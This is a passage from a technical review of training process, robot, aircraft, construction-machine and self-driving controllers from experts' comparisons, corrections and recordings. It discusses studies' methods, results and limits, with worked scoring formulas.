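The researchers also tried the direct preference method of An and colleagues, which moves the policy's actions towards those in preferred segments without fitting a reward. They used the same ten-minute comparisons as for the first preference reward. The best policy had a return of 112.19, compared with 106.83 for the reward model, but broke the biomass limit 1,857 times, or in about 12% of the 15,000 minutes tested. The second-best policy had a return of 111.29 and broke the limit 4,376 times.

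The violations were small, on average 0.016 mol per litre for the best policy, or less than half a percent of the limit. The MPC holds biomass close to the limit because production is fastest there. The direct method learned to do nearly the same thing, but a slight error put it over the limit. Labelling segments against a slightly lower limit might prevent this, but the study didn't test it.

The return used for these comparisons leaves out the penalty for violations. If the penalty is 20 times the excess, including it lowers the best direct policy's return by about 5.9 points to 106.3, just below the reward model's best. The second-best direct policy falls to about 92, below the original copy. So the direct method's lead comes largely from production that the limit was meant to prevent.

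Some of the direct method's lead may also have little to do with the expert. The method tends to copy the recorded actions, some of which came from the MPC, so it may simply have made a better copy of the MPC. Training on the same recordings without any comparisons would have tested this.

### The wrong yardstick for expertise

A policy trained on the hand-written reward has an advantage when that reward is also used for scoring. If the expert's preferences differ from the formula, a policy that follows those preferences should score lower. The gap between 108.85 and 106.83 therefore can't show which policy the expert would prefer. Gerold and colleagues could have tested this by showing the expert unlabelled finished batches from both policies, but they report no such test.

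The return is an especially awkward measure of the trade-off between biomass and product. The stated aim is to make as much penicillin as possible by the end of the batch, but the return adds up the concentration at every minute. A policy that grows biomass first and makes most of its penicillin late could finish with more product but a lower return, so this measure may undervalue the expert's long-term view.

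Training also took far more reactor time than a real plant could spare. Each policy trained for 500,000 simulated minutes, or nearly a year, and 25 policies would need almost 24 years. The comparisons took much less effort, but the policies still needed a simulator to train in. The study shows that an expert's answers can shape a process controller in sensible ways, though it is only weak evidence that they work better than a formula.

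### Tuning a controller instead of replacing it

Another approach keeps the predictive controller and uses comparisons to adjust its settings. The controller usually has only a few settings, such as how far ahead it predicts and how heavily it penalises sudden changes, so the judge has far fewer comparisons to make.

Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020), in *Preference-based MPC calibration*, developed a procedure for calibrating a controller from a person's preferences. The program proposes settings, the controller runs with them, and a person compares the result with the best run so far. The program then fits a smooth function that scores settings in agreement with all the person's answers. It chooses the next settings for a good predicted score, with a bonus for regions it hasn't tried.

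They tested it on a simulated chemical reactor cooled by a jacket of fluid. The controller had to lower the concentration of a reactant from 8.56 to 2 kmol per cubic metre within two days, without wasting energy on cooling. Zhu acted as the judge. After 50 runs and 49 comparisons, the three tuned settings worked about as well as those from an automatic search with a scoring formula. The researchers had needed several attempts to write that formula, checking each one against the judge's preferences. In a second test, on a simulated car overtaking another vehicle, they never found a satisfactory formula, but 49 comparisons still produced acceptable driving.

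These numbers are encouraging, although the judge had also developed the method and worked from written guidelines. *Human-in-the-loop controller tuning using Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Coutinho, Castillo and Reis, 2024) used an outside expert. He wanted a "fast and stable response, with minimal overshoot and moderate controller action", which again describes the goal but not how much of one quality he would trade for another. The controller was a simpler kind with two settings, and it controlled a simulated process.

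After 40 comparisons, the expert saw the result next to those of two rival methods, one that varied the settings at random and one that mapped the trade-off between accuracy and smoothness. He preferred the comparison-based result in three of five trials. With only 15 comparisons, and the rivals cut back similarly, he preferred it in all five. If he had chosen at random, he would have preferred it about one time in three, so the ten trials together favour the method, but they reflect one person's taste. Unlike the bioreactor study, they test the method by the expert's own choice between finished results.

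### Keeping the limit out of the comparisons

Tuning also offers a better way to handle limits. In the bioreactor study, the preference reward model had to learn the limit from the segments that lost comparisons. In *C-GLISp*, Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021) also ask the judge whether each run was feasible and whether it was satisfactory. The program estimates the chance of a "no" for untested settings and avoids those where it is high. This makes unsafe experiments less likely but can't rule them out, because the program learns where the limit is partly from runs that exceed it. They tested it on mathematical benchmarks and simulated driving.

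When engineers already know the limit, they can leave it in the controller and learn only the objective. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) fits a controller's cost function to comparisons of trajectories, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model. The controller then minimises the learned cost among plans that its model of the process predicts will stay within the limits. A mistake in the learned cost can therefore make the controller slow or clumsy, but it can't make the controller choose a plan that is predicted to break a limit. The controller could still break one if its model of the process is wrong, and an arbitrary learned cost doesn't guarantee stability.

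In the test, the controller had to bring three simulated masses joined by springs to rest, with a formula as the judge. When the formula could be matched exactly, 20 comparisons gave an average cost 36% above the ideal, 1,000 gave 1.3%, and randomly chosen cost functions gave 83%. Doing well was harder under a more complicated formula that gave priority to how quickly the masses settled. With 20 comparisons, the typical settling time was 16 steps, worse than the 10 steps from randomly chosen cost functions. With 1,000 comparisons, it was 8.

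El Hasnaouy and colleagues later reduced the number of comparisons needed on the same system. Their program favours pairs of trajectories whose outcome it can't predict, provided that the two differ from each other and from those already judged. The second condition matters because the outcome is always uncertain when two trajectories are nearly identical. With 40 comparisons, again judged by a formula, the controller did about as well as one trained on 300.

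### Experts who couldn't write down their own preferences

The strongest evidence on tacit skill in controller tuning comes from a physical robot. De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025), in *How to Capture Human Preference*, had a robot arm push a block to a target with a finger-like tool. An expert tuned four settings by comparing pushes, making 15 comparisons in each run, and was satisfied with the result.

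The researchers also put expert knowledge into a cost formula that combined time, distance from the target and abrupt sideways movement. The first version didn't match the expert's choices, so they adjusted the weights until the pushes the expert rated highest also had the lowest cost. This increased the weight of smoothness relative to time about 30-fold. Even then, the expert sometimes chose the push with the higher cost. This rarely happened among the very best pushes but was more common among the others, and the researchers found no pattern that explained these mismatches.

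A cost function learned from the comparisons fitted the choices better, as expected, since it was trained on them. More convincingly, an automatic search using this function found settings that produced good pushes on the real robot, and the expert agreed with the function's assessments. The function also gave a poor score to a slow push that needed a large correction at the end, which the written formula had rated well. Once the researchers saw this fault, they could describe it. As with the bioreactor rules, the comparisons brought out knowledge that the expert could have stated but hadn't.

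The learned function predicts cost from the four settings, not from the motion. It records which settings the expert liked on this robot and this task, so it couldn't score a push by a different machine.

### How close this has come to a working plant

Buildings are an easier place to try preference tuning than chemical plants, because a poor setting usually causes discomfort rather than danger. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Shi and Jones, 2025) describes a controller that asks an occupant each evening whether today was better than yesterday. Weather varies from day to day, so the program accounts for outdoor temperature when it interprets the answer, which is one way around the problem of unequal starting points. The controller improved satisfaction by up to 23% over two months, but only in a simulated building with two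 formulas in place of occupants, one scoring only energy cost and the other only comfort.

Experiments to tune a running system could also destabilise it. Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop*, prove that a controller can learn from comparisons between consecutive time steps without destabilising the system, under certain mild assumptions. Their only experiments are numerical.

Industrial operators mostly contribute in other ways. Power system operators helped design the tasks in *RL2Grid* (Donti, 2025), a benchmark for controlling electricity grids, but their expertise enters as control rules and safety limits. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), by the Dortmund group, starts with experts' written recipes for running a polymer reactor and adjusts the numbers in them. That reactor is also simulated, and the group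 lists both human feedback and trials on real equipment as future work.

Two grid projects involve operators more directly. *A Reinforcement Learning Engine with Reduced Action and State Space* (2024) describes plans for a system that recommends responses to grid emergencies. An operator could reject a bad recommendation and apply her own solution, which would help retrain the system. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026), a language model turns written operating requirements into feedback for the learning program, and grid experts check and correct that feedback during offline training. The experts' judgement reaches the controller through these corrections rather than through choices between two runs of the grid.

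## Pilots, machine operators and sonographers

Fast-jet pilots train for years, so their time is scarce and expensive. A program that modelled their judgement of good flying could score trainees' flights, demonstrate manoeuvres in a simulator and help engineers test other software. Bewley and colleagues developed a way to build such a program from comparisons of simulated flights. The defence company Thales supported the project, and its engineers helped with the simulator and the tasks.

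### Three flying tasks

In each task, a jet flies relative to a reference aircraft. The policy sets the jet's pitch, roll, yaw and thrust about once a second.

- **Follow:** the reference jet flies a straight, level path in the opposite direction. The policy has 20 seconds to turn onto that path and stay on it.
- **Chase:** the reference jet moves erratically for 20 seconds. The policy has to keep it in view at a steady distance without flying too low.
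- **Land:** the jet starts at a random height, angle and sideways offset, and has up to 25 seconds to make a safe approach to a runway. The reference aircraft marks the ideal landing position.

Bewley and colleagues argue that nobody has an unambiguous definition of good handling. Experts may agree that Chase calls for a balance between quick response and smooth flight, but disagree about what counts as smooth. For their experiments, though, they wrote a formula for each task, and a synthetic judge used it to compare whole flights. For Chase, the reward at each time step was

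−(|distance − 20| + 10 × sighting error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

The sighting error is the angle between the jet's nose and the line to the reference jet. The formula for Follow had three terms, and the formula for Land had fifteen, including g-force, thrust and a penalty for touching the ground before the runway. The researchers spent several hours making sure that the formulas led to sensible flying, and they cite that effort as a reason to learn rewards instead.

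At each time step, the learner received 30 measurements, which the researchers chose with help from aerospace engineers. They included distance, closing speed, altitude, g-force, thrust and various angles between the two aircraft. Each formula used only some of them, so the learner had to learn which ones mattered. The list contained everything the synthetic judge used, but nobody could guarantee that it would contain everything a real pilot considers.

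### Building a reward tree

Most reward models are neural networks, and nobody can read a pilot's standards off a network's weights. Bewley and Lecue, in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, had proposed a readable alternative, the reward tree. It sorts time steps with yes-or-no questions such as "is altitude below 50?" The final groups are the tree's leaves, and every time step in a leaf gets the same reward. The improved method for the jets builds a tree in four stages:

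1. The program estimates one return for each whole flight, using the Bradley-Terry model to fit the judge's comparisons.
2. It turns these returns into a reward for each leaf, by averaging over all the time steps that fall there.
3. It grows the tree. It tries splitting every leaf on every measurement, and keeps the question that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. It repeats this until no single question helps or the tree has 100 leaves.
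4. It prunes the tree by removing questions that add size without enough gain in accuracy.

The formula for the second stage is

reward of leaf = sum over flights of (return ÷ length of flight) × (time steps in leaf) ÷ (all time steps in leaf)

Suppose two 20-step flights have estimated returns of 40 and 10, or 2 and 0.5 per step. The first spends one step below an altitude of 50 and the second spends four. The low-altitude leaf gets a reward of (1 × 2 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.8, and the leaf for higher altitudes gets (19 × 2 + 16 × 0.5) / 35 = 1.3. The tree therefore assigns a lower reward to flying low. But the first flight's low step raised the low-altitude leaf's reward only because the rest of that flight was good. Bewley and colleagues found this simple way of sharing credit more robust than several more complicated schemes.

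After each new flight, the judge compares it with randomly chosen earlier ones and the program builds a new tree. A full run used 200 flights and 1,000 comparisons. The policy plans ahead much as the bioreactor's predictive controller does, searching for the next ten actions that would get the highest reward from the tree. It makes its predictions with neural networks trained beforehand on 100,000 random time steps.

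### Trees against neural networks

The researchers repeated the procedure with a neural network in place of the tree. The figures below show how far each policy fell short of one that planned with the judge's own formula. Zero means no shortfall, and 1 means flying no better than at random. Each figure is the median of ten runs.

| Task | Neural network | Reward tree | Reward tree, older way of choosing questions |
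|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The older method chose the question that made the return estimates within each leaf most similar. Choosing it by directly counting wrong predictions worked better on all three tasks. The negative figure means the learned reward guided the planner slightly better than the true formula did.

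The readable trees therefore performed somewhat worse than the networks, with the largest gap on Follow, which had the simplest formula. Trees may do relatively well when the judge's standard is complicated, but three tasks are too few to establish this. On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the judge's choices more accurately than the networks did but still produced worse flying. Tien and colleagues had found the same kind of mismatch with their simulated arm.

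Performance held up with a noisy judge until about 20% of the answers were wrong. Both trees and networks also tolerated a short-sighted judge well, and cutting the comparisons to 250 or the flights to 50 caused no major drop in performance. Networks usually outperformed trees, but their lead tended to shrink as conditions got worse. These results are encouraging for work with people, though a pilot's mistakes may be less random than the noisy judge's.

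### Reading the tree for Chase

The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves, few enough for an engineer to check. It used all four quantities in the judge's formula and correctly placed the altitude limit at 50. The policy broke that limit in only eight of 500 test flights.

The tree had not learned the ideal distance of 20. Its smallest distance threshold was 43.3, so none of its distance tests could distinguish the ideal position from a near collision. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the comparisons didn't contain enough evidence about this. An engineer reading the tree could spot the gap and ask the judge about closer flights, but the gap would be much harder to find in a neural network.

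The program can also trace a reward back to its evidence. The low reward for flying below 50 came from 30 time steps in four flights. In 49 comparisons between a flight that entered this leaf and one that entered its neighbour, the judge always preferred the flight that stayed higher. Another leaf looked suspicious because it gave a high reward for being more than 73 away from the reference jet, based on a single time step from an otherwise good flight.

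A trainee could use the tree to understand a score moment by moment. In one flight, the reward rose for 16 steps as the jet closed in, then fell sharply when the jet dropped below 50. If a real pilot had made the comparisons, a tree like this might put some of her tacit skill into words. In the bioreactor study, people watched the expert choose and then wrote down the expert's rules. The tree would produce candidate rules automatically, but only in terms of the 30 measurements.

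### No jet pilots yet

No pilot made any of these comparisons. The experiments test whether the method can recover a known formula, and they can't show whether it captures a real pilot's skill. The same tasks and figures appeared a year earlier in *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), which planned to test the method next with real human preferences about aircraft handling. The 2023 paper again left this to future work.

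Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (January 2024), reports experiments with human feedback on four benchmark tasks and lists thorough evaluations with users in real-world domains as future work. No test using jet pilots' comparisons seems to have been published since. Merk and colleagues trained an acrobatic drone on a person's comparisons, but that person had designed the drone's reward formula.

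Later projects with professional pilots have mostly recorded how they fly instead of asking what they prefer. In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) had test pilots at Turkish Aerospace fly each manoeuvre once in a simulator, and kept the roll, yaw, angle of climb and speed at each time step. They then trained an agent to fly a simulated jet, rewarding it for matching those numbers and penalising abrupt control movements. The agent learned loops, barrel rolls and half-loops with a roll at the top, and the researchers saw similar results on 27 other trajectories created by pilots.

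They also wrote ideal versions of the manoeuvres by hand. In a loop, for example, the climb angle should rise steadily while the wings stay level. Policies trained on these versions flew more smoothly but seemed less human. The researchers treat the pilots' small departures from the ideal as noise, but some may be adjustments that a pilot makes for a good reason, and a single flight isn't enough to distinguish these from noise. Cilan and colleagues conclude that their policies match the quality of a professional pilot and mention test pilots in the evaluation, but they give no ratings from those pilots.

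### Copying 30 flights

A network trained on more than one recording of a manoeuvre can learn how a pilot varies it. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, used 30 flights by one Brazilian Air Force pilot in an F-16 simulator. The manoeuvre was a pop-up attack, in which the aircraft climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives towards a ground target. They chose imitation because many manoeuvres are defined by how an expert carries them out, which makes a reward hard to write.

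The network had to predict the pilot's pitch, roll and throttle commands on flights it had not seen. The best network, which also used the previous few time steps, explained 97% of the variation in those commands. Its errors were within the range of the pilot's own variation between flights.

This is a good result from so few recordings, but the test only measures predictions along a path the pilot flew. A network controlling the aircraft would also have to recover from its own mistakes, which don't appear in any of the 30 flights. The pilot's skill also can't be distinguished from personal habit in these data. Dantas and colleagues plan to add flights by more pilots.

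A second network generated up to 150 extra artificial flight recordings, and experts reviewed them. When the first network already had all the available measurements, every addition of artificial recordings made its predictions worse.

In another part of the project, pairs of simulated fighters learned from a hand-written reward for the team's position and speed relative to the enemy. Air force fighter pilots watched recordings and recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. The pilots found the behaviour plausible, but their opinions did not influence the learning because it had already finished.

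Recordings of flight instructors can also serve as a standard for students. In *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots* (2024), Guevarra, Das and colleagues trained a program to copy qualified instructors in straight and level flight. The program flags a student's errors by comparing the student's actions with its own.

### Scoring excavator operators

Excavator operators need 5 to 10 years of experience to reach expert level, according to earlier research cited in *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024). In *Automatic Evaluation of Excavator Operators using Learned Reward Functions*, Agarwal, Andrews and colleagues (2022) tried to learn from experts a scoring function that could give trainees constant feedback.

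Researchers recorded 40 people moving an excavator's bucket past obstacles in a simulator. A preset formula scored each person from 0 down to −100, with penalties for infractions such as knocking over poles. The researchers called anyone above −25 an expert. Seven people qualified, and the researchers trained a separate scoring function on recordings of five of them. They don't report how much experience any of the participants had on a real machine.

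One network learned the experts' pattern of engine torque, power and fuel use, and another learned their pattern of infractions. A new operator scores well by staying close to both patterns. To test the scores, the researchers used them as rewards for a simulated excavator, in addition to a reward for reaching the goal:

| | Experts | Goal reward only | With machine-use score | With safety score | With both |
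|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average torque (%) | 24–34 | 51.7 | 45.6 | 51.3 | 46.4 |
| Average power (%) | 10–20 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 26.8 | 23.7 |
| Average fuel use (%) | 3–5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Infractions | 0 | 35 | 18 | 0 | 1 |

The clearest improvement was that the safety score removed the infractions. But the "experts" were people who had avoided infractions under a written formula, so the network may largely have relearned that formula. A direct penalty for infractions might have worked as well, but the study didn't try one. Torque fell only slightly and stayed far above the experts' range. The policy practised only a single route of about ten metres and did no digging.

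The researchers wanted to replace human instructors' scores, which they describe as biased and noisy. They cite research on classroom teaching as evidence, but they didn't measure how instructors score excavator operators or check whether an instructor would agree with the learned scores.

The word "expert" can also mislead in newer excavator research. *ExT* (2025) used 150,000 successful digging demonstrations, equivalent to about 15 days of continuous work, but they came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Written programs supplied the demonstrations of dumping and moving the arm, and a human operator contributed only the recoveries after collisions.

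### Coaching an ultrasound robot

A sonographer finds an organ by moving a probe over the skin, tilting it and pressing with the right force. In *Coaching a Robotic Sonographer* (2024), Raina, Balakuntala and colleagues had experts teach this to a robot arm by hand. The arm scanned a phantom, an artificial model of a human bladder.

The robot mostly practised alone. A network trained to judge image quality rated each picture from 1 to 5, and this rating set the reward. At fixed intervals, the robot stopped and an expert pushed the arm until the picture scored at least 4. The program then bent the nearby part of the robot's planned path smoothly towards the expert's position, gave a small extra reward for the states along the new path, and pulled the policy towards the corrected actions.

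The researchers compared four training schedules. Each trained policy then made ten scans of up to 50 steps:

| Coaching | Good images per scan | Error in probe force |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 8.2 N |
| Every 20,000 steps | 8.2 | 3.5 N |
| Every 10,000 steps | 15.3 | 2.5 N |
| Every 5,000 steps | 21.5 | 0.7 N |

Even the lightest coaching raised the number of good images nearly fourfold. The paper reports a smaller increase, 74.4%, because it divides the gain by the coached result instead of the uncoached one. On a second phantom with an added layer of gel, the number rose from 1.5 to 5.9 with the lightest coaching and to 16.2 with the heaviest.

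Coaching took little of the experts' time. The most heavily coached policy settled after about 100,000 steps, which implies roughly 20 sessions. The uncoached policy had not settled after 200,000 steps, or about eight hours.

Raina and colleagues don't report how many experts took part or what qualifications they had. Each correction ended at a good image, so it showed the robot a solution as well as a technique. The network that set the reward also counted the good images. The tests used a phantom, which doesn't breathe, express discomfort or vary as patients do. The results are good evidence that hands-on corrections speed up practice on a phantom, but they don't show that the robot would satisfy a sonographer examining a patient.

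### A loader that learned without operators

A skid-steer loader is a compact construction machine with four wheels and a bucket. A few elite operators can rock one up onto its front wheels, then drive and spin it in that position, and some have set world records doing this. Lorentz, Egli and colleagues reported in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (November 2026) that a 5-tonne John Deere loader could do these manoeuvres by itself.

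They trained the policies in simulation with a hand-written reward for each manoeuvre. For swinging up onto the front wheels, the reward at each time step was

(1 − exp(−|pitch angle in radians|)) × penalty factor

A level machine scores 0, and one tipped 40 degrees onto its front wheels scores 0.50. The penalty factor reduces the reward if the machine leans too far back, so it can't succeed by sitting on its rear wheels. For balancing, the policy receives a fixed reward for every step the machine stays up and loses some of it for large or jerky commands.

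No operator demonstrated a manoeuvre or compared two attempts. The training data from the real loader were 1.5 hours of test commands and the resulting wheel speeds, plus 20 minutes recorded during balancing. A network trained on this data learned how the hydraulics respond, including their delays, which made the simulator realistic enough. A person drove the loader to collect data for checking the network, and to lift the machine onto two wheels for tests of a rival controller.

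On the real loader, the swing-up worked in 34 of 37 attempts. In all three failures, the arm was higher than it had been in training. The loader also crossed 75-centimetre bumps on two wheels, although it had trained only on flat ground. A fairly simple predictive controller balanced just as well in place but couldn't swing up, land softly or cross the bumps.

The policy learned a landing technique that nobody had written into the reward. It drove forward at full speed to drop the rear wheels quickly, then reversed hard just before they touched the ground, which softened the impact.

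The loader shows that a manoeuvre can be extremely hard to perform but easy to specify. An operator may be unable to explain how she keeps the machine balanced, but a tilt sensor can show whether she has succeeded. With a clear measure of success and a good simulator, a machine can find its own technique without hers. It still needed the engineers' expertise to divide the performance into four separate skills, choose the starting positions and gradually raise some penalties during training.

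This weakens the case for collecting operators' comparisons when a sensor can measure the goal. It is much less relevant to flying a chase smoothly or handling a patient gently, where it is unclear what counts as good performance. Lorentz and colleagues didn't attempt the record times or numbers of spins, and they report no judgements by skilled operators of how well the loader moved.

### Would experts agree?

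None of these studies can show how often two experts would prefer different flights:

| Study | Experts | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Bewley and colleagues | None, with formulas as judges | Nothing directly |
| Cilan and colleagues | Test pilots, number not given | One flight per manoeuvre |
| Dantas and colleagues | One air force pilot for the imitation | 30 flights |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Five high-scoring simulator users | Recorded sessions |
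| Raina and colleagues | Number not given | Corrections by hand |
| Lorentz and colleagues | None | Nothing |

None of these studies had two experts score the same performance independently. Flight instructors and surgical examiners already grade trainees on set scales, so such a test should be practical.

The fast-jet results suggest how much agreement between pilots would be enough. Suppose two pilots share one standard, and each mistakenly departs from it on 20% of pairs, the most that the method tolerated well. They would agree with each other on 68% of pairs if the mistakes were spread evenly (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and on 80% if every mistake fell on a pair that was too close to call. Agreement well below this range would suggest that the pilots were unreliable or wanted different things.

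Bewley and colleagues propose learning a separate tree for each expert, and suggest that the trees could help evaluate and train the experts. If one pilot's tree used g-force and another's didn't, the two pilots could discuss the difference, and one might change her mind.

Experts' preferences can also depend on what the behaviour is for. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes a study of 25 pilots' views on simulated aircraft for training. The pilots considered predictable behaviour essential for basic training. A judge comparing two flights would therefore need to know the purpose of the flights.

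### What recordings leave out

Experts can agree perfectly and still base their judgement on something missing from the learner's data. The fast-jet measurements include g-force but not airframe shake or control resistance. They are also taken only about once a second, so a quick wobble and its correction could go unrecorded. A pilot watching a replay might notice the wobble and reject the flight, and the tree would have to be fitted to that rejection using other measurements.

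Dantas and colleagues measured the effect of missing information. With only the seven quantities that instruments report directly, such as altitude and roll, their best network explained 67% of the variation in the pilot's commands. Adding nine others, including accelerations and rotation speed, raised this to 97%. A simpler network that considered one moment at a time explained 32% without the extra measurements and 73% with them. A record of the last few moments can therefore partly make up for missing measurements.

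The recording conditions can change the skill being recorded. In *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (2025), people controlled a simulated excavator with a keyboard while watching a flat picture. They couldn't feel the machine move or the bucket touch a rock, and they held the bucket less steadily than the trained policy did. The study attributes this partly to the coarse keyboard controls and the missing sense of touch. It also notes that the participants had their own aims, while the policy was trained to maximise the reward. Outperforming people under these conditions is weak evidence that the policy would outperform skilled operators in a real cab, and a machine trained on demonstrations recorded this way would learn to work without touch.

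Engineers can record some of what an operator feels. *ExT*'s digging policy uses the torque at each joint to respond to resistance from the soil. *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026) instead describes a digging skill learned from demonstrations with camera images and the machine's joint readings. Raina and colleagues note that one earlier ultrasound system learned how experts moved the probe but not how hard they pressed. Their own experts could correct the force directly because they had their hands on the arm. A sonographer judging the same scan from a video might see a clear image and miss that the probe was pressing too hard.

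## Road driving: raters, recorded drivers and takeovers

The air force study of pop-up attacks had 30 flights to learn from, while companies that test automated cars have logs covering millions of miles. Besides steering and speed, the logs include trained raters' scores for some manoeuvres and records of drivers taking over when an automated car did something they didn't trust.

Many recent systems that learn from these logs are end-to-end planners, in which one neural network receives camera images, the car's recent motion and an instruction such as "go left", and outputs a trajectory for the next few seconds. Engineers usually train the network to copy recorded drives first and refine it afterwards. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, explain that copying isn't enough because two trajectories can be equally far from the recorded one even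 though one is smooth and the other brakes hard for no reason. They find that preference methods for driving usually skip the reward model and differ mainly in how they build the pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories. Readers therefore can't tell from a method's name whether a person chose the preferred trajectories.

### How Waymo's raters score a trajectory

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, released 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of rare events from Waymo's logs, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or a flock of birds blocking the road. In a check on 6.4 million miles of driving, an automatic filter kept 0.1% of the distance, and people then discarded about 70% of that. Some recordings show a human driving and others show the car driving itself, so they are not purely a record of human skill.

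The ratings come from a three-step process:

1. A labeller finds the critical moment, which is the earliest point at which the hazard is visible and the car has started to respond.
2. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 possible five-second trajectories from that moment. A program sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually keeps fewer than 12.
3. A trained rater picks three, including at least one good one, and scores each from 0 to 10. A trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together.

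The scoring guide states much of the standard, like the written rules for the contractors who judged Hopper, but raters still need a driver's judgement to decide whether braking was unnecessary. Xu and colleagues don't report how often two raters gave the same trajectory the same score.

A planner's trajectory will almost never coincide with a rated one, so the rater feedback score gives credit for being close. The program measures the planned position after 3 seconds and again after 5. For each rated trajectory, it calculates

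score = rating × 0.1^excess

excess = the larger of (forward error / forward limit) and (sideways error / sideways limit), minus 1, or zero if that is negative

At 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, the sideways limit is 1 metre after 3 seconds and 1.8 metres after 5. The forward limits are four times as large. All the limits shrink at lower speeds, to half these values at walking pace. The program takes the best of the three scores at each time, averages the two results and raises any average below 4 to 4. The final score is the average across scene categories.

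Suppose the raters gave the best trajectory a 9, and the planned trajectory is 1.5 metres to one side of it after 3 seconds. The error is 1.5 times the limit, so the score at that point is 9 × 0.1^0.5, or 2.8. If the plan is back within the limits after 5 seconds, it scores 9 at that point and 5.9 overall.

Only two positions count toward the score, so a wobble between them doesn't lower it. Because the score can't fall below 4, it also doesn't separate poor plans from disastrous ones. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the planner turned right when every rated trajectory turned left, and it still scored 4. A plan that matched a trajectory rated 1 would also score at least 4.

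### Was the recorded drive the best one?

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded drives score an average of 8.13 on the 479 recordings whose ratings are public. *SWIFT* (2026) reports 8.27 for its planner on the same set, so the recorded drive can't have earned the highest possible score in every scene.

It is less clear why the recorded trajectory lost points. Raters may have disliked the manoeuvre, or it may only have been too different from anything they had rated. The three candidates came from a motion-prediction model, and Xu and colleagues don't say that the recorded trajectory was ever among them.

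The rater score shows differences between planners that their distance from the recorded drive doesn't. The two measures agreed only roughly across the 19 entries to Waymo's 2025 challenge. WayNet had one of the smallest average distances, at 2.8 metres, but a lower rater score than most. HMVLM had a larger average distance than many entries but scored near the top, at 7.74.

It is harder to show that the raters' ordering is right. Xu and colleagues added three features that they expected to improve a simple planner's driving: training on rare scenes, more cameras, and sampling several trajectories. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This checks the measure against engineers' expectations. A stronger test would compare it with crashes or with raters' opinions of the finished trajectories.

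### Training on the raters' scores

Rowe and colleagues used the ratings for training as well as testing. Their planner, Poutine, is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. It first learned from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. It then practised on the 479 rated moments, with the rater feedback score as the main reward. For each moment, it generated eight trajectories, and an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compared them:

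advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The method has no reward model, because the formula extends the three ratings in each scene to any nearby trajectory.

Poutine won the 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99 on the 1,505 test recordings, whose ratings Waymo keeps hidden. Without training on the ratings, it scored 7.91, which would still have beaten every other entry. Training on fewer than 500 rated moments therefore improved slightly on copying alone. Another entry, AutoVLA, used distance to the recorded drive as its reward and scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reward, but the two planners also had different training data and prompts.

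Scores have risen slowly since. In October, Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, listed the best published results on the hidden test, with their own 8.135 first and 8.079 second. They took an existing driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, and used 120 of the rated moments to train a small controller that sets how strongly the reasoning should influence the driving. Two papers from November report lower scores, 8.005 for SWIFT and 7.86 for *NativeDrive* (2026).

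The leading score is about the same as the recorded drives' 8.13, but the two scores come from different scenes. SWIFT scored more than a quarter of a point lower on the hidden scenes than on the public ones.

### TrajHF: copying a chosen style

Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, and its academic partners wanted a planner that could drive in a particular style. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the style is "aggressive", which can mean overtaking a cyclist instead of following behind. The method, TrajHF, works as follows:

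1. A diffusion policy learns to copy ordinary driving, from up to 6 million samples.
2. The researchers look for scenes in which style matters. Labelling them by hand was too slow, so they use records of drivers taking over, sorted into six classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". These classes supply the rules or training data for finding similar scenes in a much larger collection.
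3. A program marks the frames where the driver changes speed or direction, and people check a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, of which 3,835 were for training.
4. For each frame, the policy generates eight trajectories, and each gets a reward for being close to what the recorded driver did.
5. GRPO makes the closer trajectories more likely. A small extra term keeps the policy near its earlier behaviour, so that it doesn't forget how to drive normally.

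The reward in the fourth step is

reward = −0.5 × average distance from the recorded trajectory − 0.5 × distance at its end

In TrajHF, people supply the recorded drives and help decide which count as aggressive. The paper defines its goal in terms of trajectories that people have ranked, but nobody compares trajectories during training, and the algorithm uses neither rankings nor a reward model. TrajHF is therefore closer to learning from selected demonstrations than to the method that Christiano and colleagues used on Hopper.

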